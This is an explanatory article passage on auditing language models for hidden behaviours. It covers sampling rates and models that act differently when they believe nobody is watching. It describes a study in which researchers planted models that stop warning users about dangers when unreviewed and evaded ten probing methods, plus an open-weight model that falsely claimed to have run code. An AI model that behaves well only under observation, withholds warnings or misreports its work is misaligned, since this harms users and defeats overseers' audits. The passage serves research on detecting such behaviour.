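Planted behaviours are easier to study than those of deployed models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Deployed models also have no list of inputs to sample from. *Pando*'s models accept only descriptions of cars, films or requests, but a chatbot accepts any text, so a result given as a share of prompts means little until someone specifies which prompts to count.

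Outputs are also random. The same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and harmless answers the next nine times, so investigators need to describe behaviour as a rate, and estimating a rate takes many samples. If a behaviour appears in 2 per cent of one model's responses and 4 per cent of another's, an investigator would need about 1,140 responses from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

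The most serious problem is behaviour that depends on whether the model is being observed. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not robust to a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training and testing for its own ends. Even without deception, a model may respond differently to a conversation that looks like a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily audit conversations can be distinguished from real use, and a study of whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments makes those conversations more realistic. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also gives auditing agents different resources, including a codebase, and reports that the behaviour they bring out can depend on which resources they receive.

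In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built models that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review their answers. One, for instance, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour, with 100 responses for each, and could not distinguish these models from controls that never misbehave.

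The researchers then trained each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small fraction of the parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. When training could change 5 per cent of the parameters, all five models with a hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than their controls. When they let training change too many parameters, the controls learned it just as fast.

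The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to claim it had run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the trainable parameters, Qwen's score for false claims was 64 per cent of its score with all of them. The corresponding figure for each of the other two behaviours was 0 per cent.

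This method requires more than queries because the investigator has to alter the model, though some companies already let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights. The investigator also has to suspect a behaviour before preparing examples of it, and a positive result doesn't identify the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
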